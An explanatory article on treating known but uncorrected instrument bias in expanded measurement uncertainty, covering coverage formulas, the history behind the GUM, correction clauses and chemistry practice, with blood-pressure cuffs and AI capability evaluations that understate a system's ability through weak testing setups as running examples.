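# Including a known but uncorrected bias in expanded measurement uncertainty

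## Bias, measurement uncertainty and coverage

A measurement rarely gives the exact value of the thing measured, so laboratories report a result with a margin of uncertainty, such as a length of 100.2 mm plus or minus 0.1 mm. The standard method for calculating that margin assumes that the laboratory has already corrected the result for every known error in the instrument. But laboratories sometimes know that an instrument reads high or low, leave the reading uncorrected, and try to allow for the error by stating a wider margin. The various ways of doing this differ in how often the resulting interval contains the true value.

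A blood pressure cuff reads low in a known way. A nurse inflates the cuff until it closes the artery in the upper arm, lets the pressure fall slowly, and records the pressure at which tapping sounds start in the stethoscope as the systolic (maximum) blood pressure. Bassil and Agarwal (2025), in *Underestimation of systolic pressure in cuff-based blood pressure measurement*, cite a meta-analysis of 74 studies in which cuff readings were on average 5.7 mmHg below the true systolic pressure. They report that an error of about 5 mmHg misses 30% of patients whose systolic pressure is above 140 mmHg, the limit for hypertension. Their own experiment suggests that the error arises because pressure in the vessels beyond the cuff drops once the artery is shut. In their laboratory rig, a lower pressure there made the model artery reopen later as the cuff deflated, and in one run the cuff gave 61 mmHg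 when the true pressure was 70 mmHg. Repeating the reading does not help, because the same effect lowers the second reading too.

An AI system's score on a test of its abilities can be too low in the same way. If the testers use weak prompts, too few tools or too small a computing budget (under-elicitation), the score understates what the system can do, and repeating the test under the same conditions does not remove the error.

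### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the GUM, or the Guide. JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement), a body of eight international organisations.

The *measurand* is the quantity to be measured, and it must be defined in enough detail for the accuracy required. In the Guide's example of a steel bar nominally one metre long, the definition must specify temperature and air pressure if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. The choice of measurand also determines whether there is a bias. If the measurand is an AI system's score with a particular prompt and set of tools, a weak prompt causes no error, but it does if the tester presents the score as a measure of what the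 system can do at its best. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, similarly argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. For the most advanced systems, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats the upper bound of performance, which is a different quantity from average performance, as the pressing question.

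The *error* of a reading is the reading minus the true value. JCGM divides it into two parts by imagining infinitely many readings taken under the same conditions. The *systematic error* is the mean of those readings minus the true value, and the *random error* is the individual reading minus that mean. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the systematic error. Because the systematic error cannot be known exactly, JCGM's separate vocabulary of metrology defines *bias* as an *estimate of a systematic measurement error*.

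A *correction*, in the same vocabulary, is a *compensation for an estimated systematic effect*. It can be an amount to add, a factor to multiply by, or a figure from a table. Medical researchers make corrections when they change instruments partway through a long study. For example, *Midlife blood pressure predicts future diastolic dysfunction independently of blood pressure* used published conversion equations to adjust readings from an older type of meter for comparison with readings from a later one.

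*Uncertainty* describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. It differs from the error of a reading, which is a single unknown number, so a reading can be almost exactly right by luck and still have a large uncertainty. An uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation is a *standard uncertainty*. A measurement usually has several sources of uncertainty, which are combined into the *combined standard uncertainty*, u_c. If the sources are independent and add directly to the result, u_c is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard uncertainties.

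Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, give an invented but realistic example. A machine inspects parts 100 mm long. To check it, an operator measures a reference standard 15 times, and the average comes out 4.0 μm below the standard's calibrated length. The 15 readings have a standard deviation of 3.0 μm, the reference standard has an uncertainty of its own of 1.5 μm, and everything else contributes 5.0 μm. Then

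u_c = √(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 5.3 μm.

The last two terms under the root are there because the operator knows the bias only approximately. The sum does not include the bias itself, 4.0 μm. This is the u_c that would apply if the operator had corrected the reading.

A laboratory multiplies u_c by a *coverage factor*, k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the *expanded uncertainty*, U = k·u_c. It then reports the interval y ± U, where y is the reading. The probability that this interval contains the true value is its *coverage*. For a normal distribution, k = 2 gives 95.4%, which the Guide rounds to about 95%. This is the nominal coverage, meaning the coverage the laboratory claims. For the inspection machine, U is 10.6 μm.

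These definitions have been fairly stable. The committee considered redefining uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand that remains after a measurement, and about two thirds of the 450 respondents to a 2025 webinar poll supported this. However, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the vocabulary working group kept the old definition in the draft that the committee agreed to put to a vote. The Guide gained an amendment in 2026, which ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026) lists as valid, but the amendment concerns nonlinear measurement models.

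### The sign of the bias

The bias δ is the reading minus the true value, so it is negative when the instrument reads low. For the cuff's systolic reading, δ is −5.7 mmHg. Bassil and Agarwal report that the same cuff overestimates diastolic (minimum) pressure by 5.5 mmHg on average, so δ for that reading is +5.5 mmHg.

The correction has the opposite sign to the bias. The signs are easy to confuse because the Guide discusses the uncorrected case in terms of the known correction, b, rather than the bias, δ. Since b = −δ, the corrected result is y − δ, or equally y + b. For example, with δ = −5.7 mmHg, a systolic reading of 136 mmHg becomes 141.7 mmHg after correction, which is above the 140 mmHg limit.

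If an instrument reads low and nobody corrects the bias, the true value tends to lie above the reading, so the upper side of the interval is the *exposed side*. If the instrument reads high, the exposed side is the lower one.

### The coverage formula

Write Y for the true value of the measurand. The reading is then

y = Y + δ + ε,

where ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation u_c. It holds the scatter of the readings and also whatever error remains in the estimate of δ, which means treating a fixed but unknown error as if it had a probability, a step that statisticians dispute. Variation in the bias from case to case belongs in ε as well. The cuff's 5.7 mmHg is an average over many people, and in any one patient the shortfall may be larger or smaller.

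Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write an AI score in nearly the same form. In their model, the score on a test item is the system's true capability on that item, plus systematic shifts from the phrasing, settings and surrounding context, plus random error. They observe that almost all current evaluations average the correct answers, which assumes that the shifts are zero. Their own estimates of capability rest on a milder assumption, that the shifts from rewording a question average to zero over all the natural ways of wording it. That may be fair for wording, but it describes under-elicitation poorly, because taking away a tool the system could have used will mostly lower the score.

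Now suppose a laboratory reports an interval from y − U₋ to y + U₊. The two arms can differ in length, and the notation is that of Phillips and colleagues. The interval contains the true value when

y − U₋ ≤ Y ≤ y + U₊.

Put Y + δ + ε in place of y, and Y cancels. The left-hand inequality becomes ε ≤ U₋ − δ and the right-hand one becomes ε ≥ −U₊ − δ. So the interval succeeds exactly when

−U₊ − δ ≤ ε ≤ U₋ − δ.

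Dividing ε by u_c gives a standard normal variable. With Φ(x) for the probability that such a variable is below x,

coverage = Φ((U₋ − δ)/u_c) − Φ((−U₊ − δ)/u_c).

The formula also separates the two ways the interval can miss the true value. The true value lies above the interval with probability Φ((−U₊ − δ)/u_c), and below it with probability 1 − Φ((U₋ − δ)/u_c). Neither probability depends on the true value, so with a constant bias and a constant u_c the coverage is the same for every part the machine measures.

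Correcting the reading removes the bias δ from the model, so an interval of ±k·u_c around the corrected result has the nominal coverage, Φ(k) − Φ(−k).

### Coverage when the laboratory ignores the bias

The simplest thing to do with a known bias is nothing: report y ± k·u_c as if δ were zero. Let r be the bias ratio, the size of the bias divided by u_c. For an instrument that reads low, δ = −r·u_c, and the formula becomes

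coverage = Φ(k + r) − Φ(r − k).

With k = 2 it gives these figures:

| Bias ratio r | Coverage | True value above the interval | True value below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 84.1% | under 0.01% |

For an instrument that reads high by the same amount, the last two columns swap and the coverage stays the same. The row for r = 2 is easy to check without a table of Φ. The upper limit is 2u_c above the reading, and the reading is on average 2u_c too low, so the upper limit equals the true value on average and is below it half the time.

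Statisticians have found matching coverage figures in other settings. *Bias and Coverage*, a chapter of online course notes, derives the coverage formula for symmetric intervals with a multiplier of 1.96, which gives 95% coverage when there is no bias. Coverage falls to 83%, 48% and 15% when the ratio of bias to standard deviation is 1, 2 and 3. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) deals with curves fitted to noisy data, where smoothing introduces a bias. When that bias is half a standard deviation, a nominal 95% interval has 92.1% coverage. Smoothing over a window 50% wider raises the ratio to about 1.4 and reduces coverage to 71.9%.

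A bias of half a standard uncertainty lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, but it nearly triples the chance that the true value lies above the interval, from 2.3% to 6.7%. The coverage column shows only part of this increase because misses below the interval become less frequent. By r = 1, more than 99% of all misses are above the interval. The inspection machine has a bias of 4.0 μm and a u_c of 5.3 μm, so r is about 0.75. If its operator ignores the bias, coverage is 89%, and the part is longer than the upper limit about 11% of the time and shorter than the lower limit about 0.3% of the time.

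How much this matters depends on which limit the decision relies on. If an instrument reads low, someone who only needs to know that a part is not too short is safer than the nominal coverage implies. Someone who needs to know that a patient's blood pressure is under 140 mmHg, or that an AI system's ability is under some danger threshold, relies on the upper limit, which the true value exceeds more often than the nominal coverage implies.

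The readings alone do not reveal the problem. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) separates two causes of poor coverage, intervals of the wrong width and intervals in the wrong place, and proposes a diagnostic called bias-eliminated coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the average of the estimates rather than the true value. In the model above, that average is Y + δ, and the interval y ± 2u_c contains it 95.4% of the time however large δ is. A laboratory that compares its instrument only with itself will therefore find nothing wrong with its intervals, and it needs an outside reference to detect that they are in the wrong place.

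Collecting more data makes the coverage worse, because the random part of u_c shrinks while the bias stays the same, so r increases. Suppose an AI system would score 65% on a benchmark if properly elicited but averages 60% under the testers' setup, and u_c includes only the sampling error from a finite number of independent questions. With 100 questions, u_c is 4.9 percentage points, r is about 1, and the interval of ±2u_c contains the 65% about 84% of the time. Coverage falls to 48% with 400 questions and to 14% with 900, where the interval is a third as wide as with 100.

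## How systematic errors were combined before the Guide

For at least thirty years before the Guide appeared in 1993, metrologists argued about systematic errors of unknown size and sign. They were not divided over known biases. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, said in one sentence that anyone who knew a bias exactly would subtract it as a correction. A laboratory cannot do this if it knows only that its reference weight is within 2 mg of the stated mass. Any error in the weight shifts every weighing by the same amount, but the laboratory has only the limits of ±2 mg to work with.

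A laboratory with several such limits can add them or take the square root of the sum of their squares. Metrologists later applied the same two rules to known biases. Phillips and colleagues proposed adding the bias to the expanded uncertainty, a method called SUMU, while a rival method, RSSU, takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the two. But the main reason for squaring, that errors of unknown sign will probably cancel in part, does not apply to a bias known to be −4.0 μm, because its sign is known.

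### How much the choice of rule matters

Eisenhart used a household example. A man adds up his 20 outstanding cheques, ignoring the cents, and gets $312. He then adds 50 cents per cheque to make up for the missing cents, which brings the total to $322. Each cheque now contributes an error of at most 50 cents, so adding the limits gives ±$10. For the error to be that large, every cheque would have to be wrong by the full 50 cents in the same direction. A narrower answer needs an assumption about how the errors are distributed:

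| Assumption about each cheque's error | Limits on the total |
|---|---|
| None beyond the 50-cent limit | ±$10.00, certain |
| Always 50 cents, plus or minus with equal chance | ±$4.00, about 95% |
| Any value up to 50 cents equally likely | ±$2.53, 95% |
| Normal, with 50 cents as two standard deviations | ±$2.19, 95% |
| Small errors likelier than large ones (triangular distribution) | ±$1.79, 95% |
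| Normal, with 50 cents as three standard deviations | ±$1.46, 95% |

The second row corrects Eisenhart's printed value of ±$7.00. That value is the sum of 14 errors of 50 cents in one direction, without subtracting the six errors in the other direction.

Squaring the 50-cent limits directly gives √(20 × 0.50²) = $2.24, less than a quarter of what adding them gives.

Eisenhart admitted that probability theory does not strictly apply here, because each rounding error is a fixed number and so is their sum. The 95% describes how often the man would be right if he made this calculation regularly and the cents followed the assumed distribution. They probably do not, since shops often set prices such as $2.98. For real instruments with many similar sources of error, Eisenhart thought the "equally likely" assumption was slightly conservative but safe. Because the answer depends heavily on the assumption,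 he wanted anyone making such a calculation to state the one they used.

### Reporting the two kinds of error separately

Eisenhart was willing to combine systematic errors with each other, but not with the random error. He wanted laboratories to report the standard deviation of the measurement process and credible bounds on its systematic error separately.

To show why a single figure can be inadequate, Eisenhart compared two processes. The first has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a bias of 0.97, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 and no bias. Their root-mean-square errors are the same, so they would rank equally on a single figure based on squares. Eisenhart considered the first more accurate for most purposes, because its errors exceed 1.5 in about 2% of readings, against 13% for the second. But someone who can tolerate errors only up to 0.9 would do better with the second,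 which exceeds that limit in 37% of readings, against about 61% for the first.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) took a similar approach in its code of practice, which Campion, Burns and Williams wrote in 1973. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, reproduces the main recommendations from the 1980 printing. Laboratories were to keep random and systematic uncertainties separate throughout a calculation, estimate each systematic component as a maximum value, and list these components individually. For the most accurate work, they were to report the corrected mean, the random uncertainty and the systematic uncertainty separately. The code discouraged giving an overall uncertainty, but a laboratory that gave one also had to state the two separate uncertainties and explain how it had combined them.

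The code left open how to combine the systematic components with each other. Colclough, who himself worked at the NPL, cites the code and Eisenhart to illustrate how people who accepted the distinction between random and systematic error were still tempted to square the systematic limits.

### The engineers' two formulas

Many users wanted one number. Engineers had two formulas for it:

U_ADD = B + tS

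U_RSS = √(B² + (tS)²)

Here B is the estimated limit of the systematic error, S is the standard deviation of the average reading, and t is a factor from Student's t-distribution, close to 2 when there are many readings. The formulas were also called U99 and U95 because they gave roughly 99% and 95% coverage, according to *Are you certain about uncertainties?*, a column by the engineer Ronald Dieck in Chemical Processing. Dieck explains that these percentages came from simulation. He avoids the word "confidence" because S is a statistic calculated from data, while B is an estimate that may rest on judgement.

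Both percentages follow from a simple model in which the systematic error is a random draw from a normal distribution, B is twice that distribution's standard deviation, and t is 2. U_RSS is then exactly two standard deviations of the total error, which gives 95.4% coverage. U_ADD gives 99.5% when B and tS are equal, but only about 97% when one is a tenth of the other. The 99% figure therefore fits cases where B and tS are similar in size.

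The model also assumes that the systematic error varies from case to case. A plant with a single flow meter has the same systematic error every day, so the percentages describe results across many plants rather than one plant's results over time.

### The case for squaring

Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, conceded that if no error can exceed its limit, the total cannot exceed the sum of the limits, and that no other rule guarantees this. Muller, who worked at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) but was giving his personal view, reported that most users had nevertheless stopped adding the limits, mainly because the intervals were unrealistically wide. Wide intervals can also hide undiscovered errors, because two results that should look inconsistent will seem to agree.

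Muller wanted laboratories to stop using limits, even limits combined by root sum of squares, and to estimate a standard deviation for every error, systematic or not. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, whatever the shape of the distributions. The squares of limits do not generally add this way. For example, if two independent errors are each equally likely to be anywhere between −a and +a, the 95% limit for each is 0.95a, and the root sum of squares is 1.34a. The true 95% limit for the sum is 1.55a, so the calculated limit is 13% too small. With 50% limits, the same method gives a result 21% too large.

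One objection was that a standard deviation for a systematic error is largely guesswork. Muller reasonably replied that measured standard deviations are also rough, since one calculated from ten readings is uncertain by 24%. A more basic objection was that an error that never changes has no spread, and so no standard deviation to estimate. Muller answered that probability can also describe a judgement about an unknown quantity, and that the same mathematical rules apply.

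He also doubted that the division of errors into random and systematic was stable. An error that is random when one laboratory calibrates a weight becomes systematic for everyone who uses the weight afterwards.

### Recommendation INC-1

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked the BIPM to find a common approach. Muller had just written his paper, but held it back until laboratories had answered the BIPM's questionnaire, to avoid influencing their answers. According to JCGM's foreword to the Guide, the BIPM sent the questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and 21 replied. Almost all wanted an agreed procedure for combining uncertainties into a single total, but they disagreed on what it should be.

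Experts from 11 national laboratories then met and wrote Recommendation INC-1 (1980), which Collé and Karp reprint in full in *Measurement Uncertainties* (1987). The experts agreed with Muller. They sorted uncertainty components into category A, which a laboratory evaluates by statistical methods, and category B, which it evaluates by any other means. They warned that these categories do not always match the old division into random and systematic, and advised against the term "systematic uncertainty" as misleading. The laboratory assigns each category B component a quantity that approximates a variance, "the existence of which is assumed". It then combines all the components as variances and must state any coverage factor it applies.

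That assumption made agreement possible. The uncertainty of a reference weight with limits of ±2 mg can be combined with the random errors, although a detailed report must still list it as a component and say how it was evaluated. Under the method the Guide later adopted, a laboratory with no reason to favour any value within the limits treats them all as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 2/√3 = 1.15 mg. The laboratory then includes this in the sum in the same way as the scatter of the readings.

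Muller himself had argued against assuming that all values between two limits are equally likely. He gave the example of a temperature that swings between its limits like a pendulum. It spends most of its time near the limits, so its standard deviation is 22% larger than the assumption implies.

The CIPM cautiously approved the recommendation in 1981 as a possible basis for "an eventual agreement". In October 1986 a working group under Collé began turning the recommendation's five short points into a detailed document, which became the Guide.

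### What the older formula covers

In clause G.5 of the Guide, JCGM compares the new method with a formula often found in the earlier literature:

U′ = √(t²s² + 3u²)

Here s is the standard uncertainty from repeated readings, and u is the standard uncertainty from all the components known only by their limits. Each limit a contributes a²/3 to u², so 3u² is just the sum of the squared limits. The formula is therefore U_RSS, with the individual limits squared and added to give B². The Guide's method gives

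U = t√(s² + u²).

The value of t can differ slightly between the two formulas but is usually close to 2. The older formula in effect multiplies u by √3, or 1.73, while the Guide multiplies it by about 2. This difference hardly matters when the scatter of the readings dominates, but it makes the older interval up to 13% narrower when the limits dominate.

The cheques are the extreme case, because there are no repeated readings and s is zero. The standard uncertainty is u = √(20 × 0.50²/3) = $1.29. The older formula gives 1.73 × 1.29 = $2.24, which is the square root of the sum of the squared limits. The Guide's method, with the exact 95% factor of 1.96, gives $2.53, the same as Eisenhart's "equally likely" row. If all errors within the limits are equally likely, the ±$2.53 interval contains the true total 95% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the ±$2.24 interval.

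JCGM notes that small departures from a normal distribution barely change the 91.7% figure. With just two equal limits, the older formula's coverage is already down to 91.4%. With only one limit, a, the older interval is ±a and always contains the true value, while the Guide's is ±1.13a, which is wider than the largest possible error. JCGM acknowledges that a single dominant limit can produce such results and advises treating these cases individually.

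Both formulas assume that the errors partly cancel. The comparison shows only that the older formula falls short of 95% even when they do, so it is not an argument against simply adding the limits.

### Objections to the settlement

Colclough made the fullest case against INC-1. He called the older approach the "orthodox" theory and the new one the "randomatic" theory, because it treats every error as random. For him, uncertainty meant the largest error one could reasonably conceive of in a particular, fully specified experiment. Everyone who repeats that experiment gets the same systematic error, so he treated it as a constant and added the limits directly. Two systematic errors with limits of ±a can together reach 2a, whereas taking the square root of the sum of the squared limits gives 1.41a. If both errors lie near the same limit, the true value will be outside the narrower interval virtually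 every time.

The usual reply is that such bad luck is improbable. Colclough asked what population of experiments that probability refers to. A barometer's zero error might count as a draw from the zero errors of all barometers of the same design, and he accepted that a laboratory could use such a population if it knew enough about it. But the errors in that population need not average zero, and he pointed out that many uncorrected errors can have only one sign. A standard deviation measures spread around the average, so it does not capture an average error that differs from zero. He compared the problem to betting on several dice with unknown biases. No sensible gambler, he argued, would assume that the biases cancel out unless someone had picked the dice at random from a collection in which they do.

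This objection is strongest for errors in the same direction, since ten errors that all make the reading too low do not cancel at all. A laboratory with ten unrelated errors of unknown sign can reasonably expect some cancellation, even though nobody can check the exact percentage.

Colclough also thought the orthodox side had labelled too many errors systematic. If a laboratory uses a value that someone else measured, the random part of that value's error remains random, just as the throw of a die is random no matter who throws it. Laboratories could therefore add more of their error components in quadrature than they had been.

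He proposed a worst-case calculation for any error that was truly constant. The laboratory adds the systematic limits in each direction, shifts the distribution of random errors to each end of the resulting range, and sets the interval wide enough for both positions. This amounts to U_ADD when the limits are symmetric. The laboratory can then claim coverage of at least 95%, but cannot say how much more.

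Michael Grabe, a German metrologist, later developed a general alternative to the Guide on the same premise. He treats each unknown systematic error as a constant within limits, works out the worst case for the final result, and adds that to a confidence interval for the random error.

These objections did not change the Guide's method. Forbes and Perruchet (2006), in *Measurement Systems Analysis*, think the Guide is right to treat unknown systematic effects like any other source of uncertainty. But they say some readers took this to mean they should not speak of bias at all. They see no reason to avoid the word when a laboratory can test its method against a more accurate reference, because the comparison gives an estimate of the error's size and sign.

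## Why the Guide requires correction, and why laboratories sometimes leave a bias in

Under the Guide, a laboratory that has estimated the size and sign of a bias should correct the reading for it. The Guide allows few exceptions and discourages stating a wider uncertainty instead. Many laboratories do so anyway because correcting costs too much, they do not trust their estimate of the bias, or the rules of their field forbid a correction.

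### The clauses on correction

Clause 3.2.3 of the Guide covers systematic effects that a laboratory has recognised, such as the influence of temperature on an instrument. The laboratory can measure the effect and, if it is significant at the required accuracy, apply a correction. JCGM assumes that, after correction, the remaining error from that effect has an expected value of zero. The correction may still be wrong, but the laboratory has no reason to expect the remaining error to be positive rather than negative.

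In clause 3.2.4, the Guide generally assumes that the laboratory has corrected the result for every recognised significant systematic effect and has made every effort to find such effects. Its example is a voltmeter connected across a high-resistance resistor. The meter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage being measured. The laboratory can calculate the correction from the electrical properties of the meter and the resistor, but it knows those properties only approximately, so it includes their uncertainty in u_c. It does not include the reduction in voltage itself, because the correction has removed that effect from the result.

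Clause 3.4.4 lets a laboratory ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with u_c. JCGM gives no threshold, but the coverage formula helps in judging which biases are small enough to ignore. With k = 2, ignoring a bias of one tenth of u_c lowers coverage from 95.4% to 95.3%, and the true value falls outside the interval on the side opposite the bias 2.9% of the time instead of 2.3%. A bias of half of u_c is harder to call insignificant, since it nearly triples the 2.3% figure.

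In the note to clause 6.3.1, JCGM says that enlarging the uncertainty instead of applying a known, significant correction "should be avoided", and that only "very special circumstances" justify leaving the correction out. Clause F.2.4.5 covers one such circumstance.

### One correction for a whole range

Clause F.2.4.5 is about instruments whose bias changes over their range. A temperature sensor, for instance, may need a different correction, b(t), at each temperature t. Its expanded uncertainty, U(t), may vary too. Some laboratories want to give a single uncertainty for the whole range, so they leave the readings alone and report

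Y(t) = y(t) ± (U_max + b_max),

where U_max is the largest expanded uncertainty in the range and b_max is the largest correction. JCGM accepts that calculating a separate correction and uncertainty for every reading can be unacceptably expensive. But it offers a better shortcut, which is to apply the average correction over the range from t₁ to t₂:

b̄ = (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ b(t) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂.

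The laboratory adds b̄ to every reading. The standard uncertainty of the result then has three parts:

u_c² = mean of u²[y(t)] + mean of u²[b(t)] + mean of [b(t) − b̄]².

The first term covers every source of uncertainty except the correction, and the second covers the uncertainty in determining b(t). The third accounts for using an average correction, which is too large at some temperatures and too small at others.

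Suppose the correction for a sensor rises steadily from 0.1 °C to 0.5 °C across its range. Each correction has an uncertainty of 0.05 °C, and all other sources together contribute 0.10 °C. Correcting each reading individually would give an expanded uncertainty of 0.22 °C with k = 2. If the laboratory leaves the readings uncorrected and adds the largest correction to that uncertainty, the interval is ±0.72 °C. If it applies the average correction of 0.3 °C to every reading, the third term, the variance of the correction around its average, is 0.4²/12. This makes u_c 0.16 °C and the interval ±0.32 °C, less than half as wide as with no correction.

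Using an average correction makes coverage uneven. If the errors are normally distributed, the ±0.32 °C interval contains the true temperature about 96% of the time on average over the range. But coverage is 99.6% in the middle, where the average correction is exactly right, and only 86% at each end, where it is off by 0.2 °C. For someone who uses the sensor only near one end, the interval would miss the true temperature about one time in seven, nearly always in the same direction. JCGM therefore asks laboratories that use an average correction to state clearly what U represents.

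### Realistic uncertainty and safety limits

In Annex E of the Guide, JCGM explains why it prefers a realistic uncertainty. Many older methods aimed for a "safe" value that would never be too small, and laboratories often made it deliberately large. If the stated uncertainty is too small, people trust the result too much, sometimes with disastrous consequences. If it is too large, they may buy more expensive instruments than they need, scrap good products or turn down a competent calibration laboratory.

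The note to clause 6.3.1 also warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. An uncertainty describes how well the laboratory knows the value. A safety limit also depends on what happens if the value is wrong, which the laboratory may not know. The same weighing might be used to price a parcel or to measure out a drug, and the two users will want different margins. JCGM lets users multiply the stated uncertainty by their own factor, provided they start from a realistic figure and state the factor so that others can recover the original uncertainty.

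Users need to be able to recover the standard uncertainty from the expanded uncertainty because one laboratory's result is often an input to another's calculation. The inspection machine described by Phillips and colleagues reads 4.0 μm short and has a u_c of 5.3 μm. If its operator adds the bias to the expanded uncertainty, the reported uncertainty is ±14.6 μm with k = 2. A customer who halves this to recover the standard uncertainty gets 7.3 μm instead of 5.3 μm, and the reading is still 4.0 μm short.

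The mistake grows if the customer lays ten parts end to end and adds up the readings. The customer treats the ten errors as independent and calculates an interval of ±2 × 7.3 × √10, or ±46 μm. But the total is 40 μm short on average, which leaves only about 6 μm of the upper margin for all other errors. If those other errors are independent from part to part, the interval contains the true length about 60% of the time. Corrected readings would have given a narrower interval, ±33 μm, with 85% coverage. This is still below 95% because the customer treats the errors as independent, although all ten corrections rely on the same estimate of the bias.

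### Practical reasons for leaving a bias in

Phillips and colleagues strongly prefer correction, but they wrote their guidelines for factories, where correction can be impractical. Some automated instruments lock users out of the software that records the results. Others lack a sensor for the temperature or humidity that causes the bias. Staff could correct each reading by hand, but this is slow and error-prone when there are many readings.

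The bias may also be too small to affect the product's value. Phillips and colleagues describe a maker of position indicators that read about 0.5% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.1% between indicators. The specification allows a relative uncertainty of 1%, and an indicator two standard deviations above the average reads only 0.7% too high, so the maker has little reason to pay for adjusting every unit.

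*Treatment of uncorrected bias*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a scientific reason for not correcting a bias. A laboratory may have documented a bias without fully understanding its cause, or the bias may not be repeatable. In these cases, NIST considers it best to report the reading as taken and adjust the uncertainty. This is much more permissive than JCGM's "very special circumstances".

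Chemists often face this problem. To measure a pesticide in food, a laboratory must first extract it, and some of the pesticide stays behind. The fraction extracted is the *recovery*, R. If the recovery is 70%, a sample containing 100 μg/kg gives an average reading of 70 μg/kg. Dividing the reading by 0.7 corrects it only if the recovery for that sample is also 70%.

Often the laboratory cannot be sure that its estimate of recovery is right for the sample being tested. In *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, written for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999) point out that recovery can differ between foods, between specimens of the same food, and between concentrations. Laboratories commonly estimate recovery by adding a known amount of the pesticide to a sample, but the added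 pesticide may be easier to extract than the pesticide already there. If so, the estimated recovery is too high and the corrected result is still too low.

Horwitz and Albert, in *The Concept of Uncertainty as Applied to Chemical Measurements*, argue that the Guide's approach does not transfer easily to chemistry. In their view, correctable biases dominate physical measurements, whereas in chemistry random error dominates and bias is hard to identify and remove. This is a good reason not to trust a doubtful correction, but a much weaker reason not to correct a 30% loss that the laboratory has measured in many samples of the same kind.

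### Rules against correction

Sometimes a laboratory is not free to choose whether to correct. Suppose the legal limit for the pesticide is 90 μg/kg. A reading of 70 μg/kg complies, but the corrected value of 100 μg/kg does not. Thompson and colleagues note that some legislators set limits expecting inspectors to use uncorrected results. Correcting the results without changing such a limit would make the law stricter than the legislators intended.

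Accreditation or regulatory guidelines may also bar medical laboratories from correcting the results they report, according to Westgard's *uncertainty in uncertainty*. The commentary criticises ISO 20914, a standard on uncertainty for medical laboratories, for not explaining how to include a clinically significant bias that the laboratory can neither eliminate nor correct.

Thompson and colleagues recommend correcting for recovery unless there is a specific reason not to. The reasons they accept are that the limit was set using uncorrected data, that recovery is close to 100%, or that the method is *empirical*. In an empirical method, the measurand is whatever the prescribed procedure extracts, so the pesticide left behind is not part of it.

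AOAC International, an association that validates analytical methods, agreed with the scientific principles behind the recommendation but not with correction as a general policy. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted the guidelines without the two sentences that call for correction and list the exceptions. The Codex version on the website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) still requires laboratories to state whether they have corrected a result and, if so, by how much and on what basis. This at least lets readers tell whether two results are comparable.

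### Eurachem's tests

Eurachem, a European network of organisations concerned with the quality of chemical analysis, turns these considerations into a sequence of decisions in *Treatment of an observed bias* (2017). It advises laboratories to ignore a negligible bias, since removing it takes resources. If the bias is not negligible, the laboratory should first try to eliminate it by changing the method.

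If that is impossible or impractical, the laboratory checks whether the rules require a correction, forbid it or leave the choice open. Where the choice is open, Eurachem supports correction if the laboratory can determine the bias reliably and the same correction procedure works for every kind of sample the method covers. The laboratory also has to find out whether the bias is a fixed amount or grows with the concentration, because this determines whether to add a correction to the result or multiply the result by a factor.

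Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting a bias of unknown cause. A laboratory can calculate a correction without knowing the cause, but knowing it helps the laboratory judge whether the bias will be the same on another day or in a different sample.

Finally, the correction has to reduce the uncertainty by a useful amount. Under Eurachem's criterion, the uncertainty of the correction must be smaller than the uncertainty from leaving the bias in.

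### When a correction makes the result worse

The last test has a simple mathematical form. Let u_b be the standard uncertainty of the bias estimate and u₁ the standard uncertainty from everything else, so that u_c² = u₁² + u_b². Assume that the bias estimate is unbiased and its error is independent of the other errors.

Without a correction, the error of the reading has mean δ and variance u₁². Its mean squared error, the average of the squared difference from the true value, is

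u₁² + δ².

Subtracting the estimated bias removes δ but brings in the error of the estimate. The mean squared error becomes

u₁² + u_b².

Correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only if the bias δ is larger in magnitude than u_b, the standard uncertainty of its estimate.

For the inspection machine, u₁ is 5.0 μm and u_b is √(3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 1.7 μm. If the true bias is −4.0 μm, the root-mean-square error is √(5.0² + 4.0²) = 6.4 μm without the correction and 5.3 μm with it.

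Suppose a similar machine has a true bias of only −1.0 μm, and its operator reads the reference standard twice instead of 15 times. Then u_b = √(3.0²/2 + 1.5²) = 2.6 μm. The root-mean-square error is 5.1 μm without the correction and 5.6 μm with it, so this operator does better not to correct the reading.

In practice, a laboratory has only an estimate of δ, and the square of that estimate exceeds δ² by u_b² on average. Subtracting u_b² removes this average excess. On this basis, correction is worthwhile when the estimated bias is more than √2 (about 1.4) times u_b. The first machine's estimated bias of 4.0 μm is well above this threshold, at 2.4 times its u_b.

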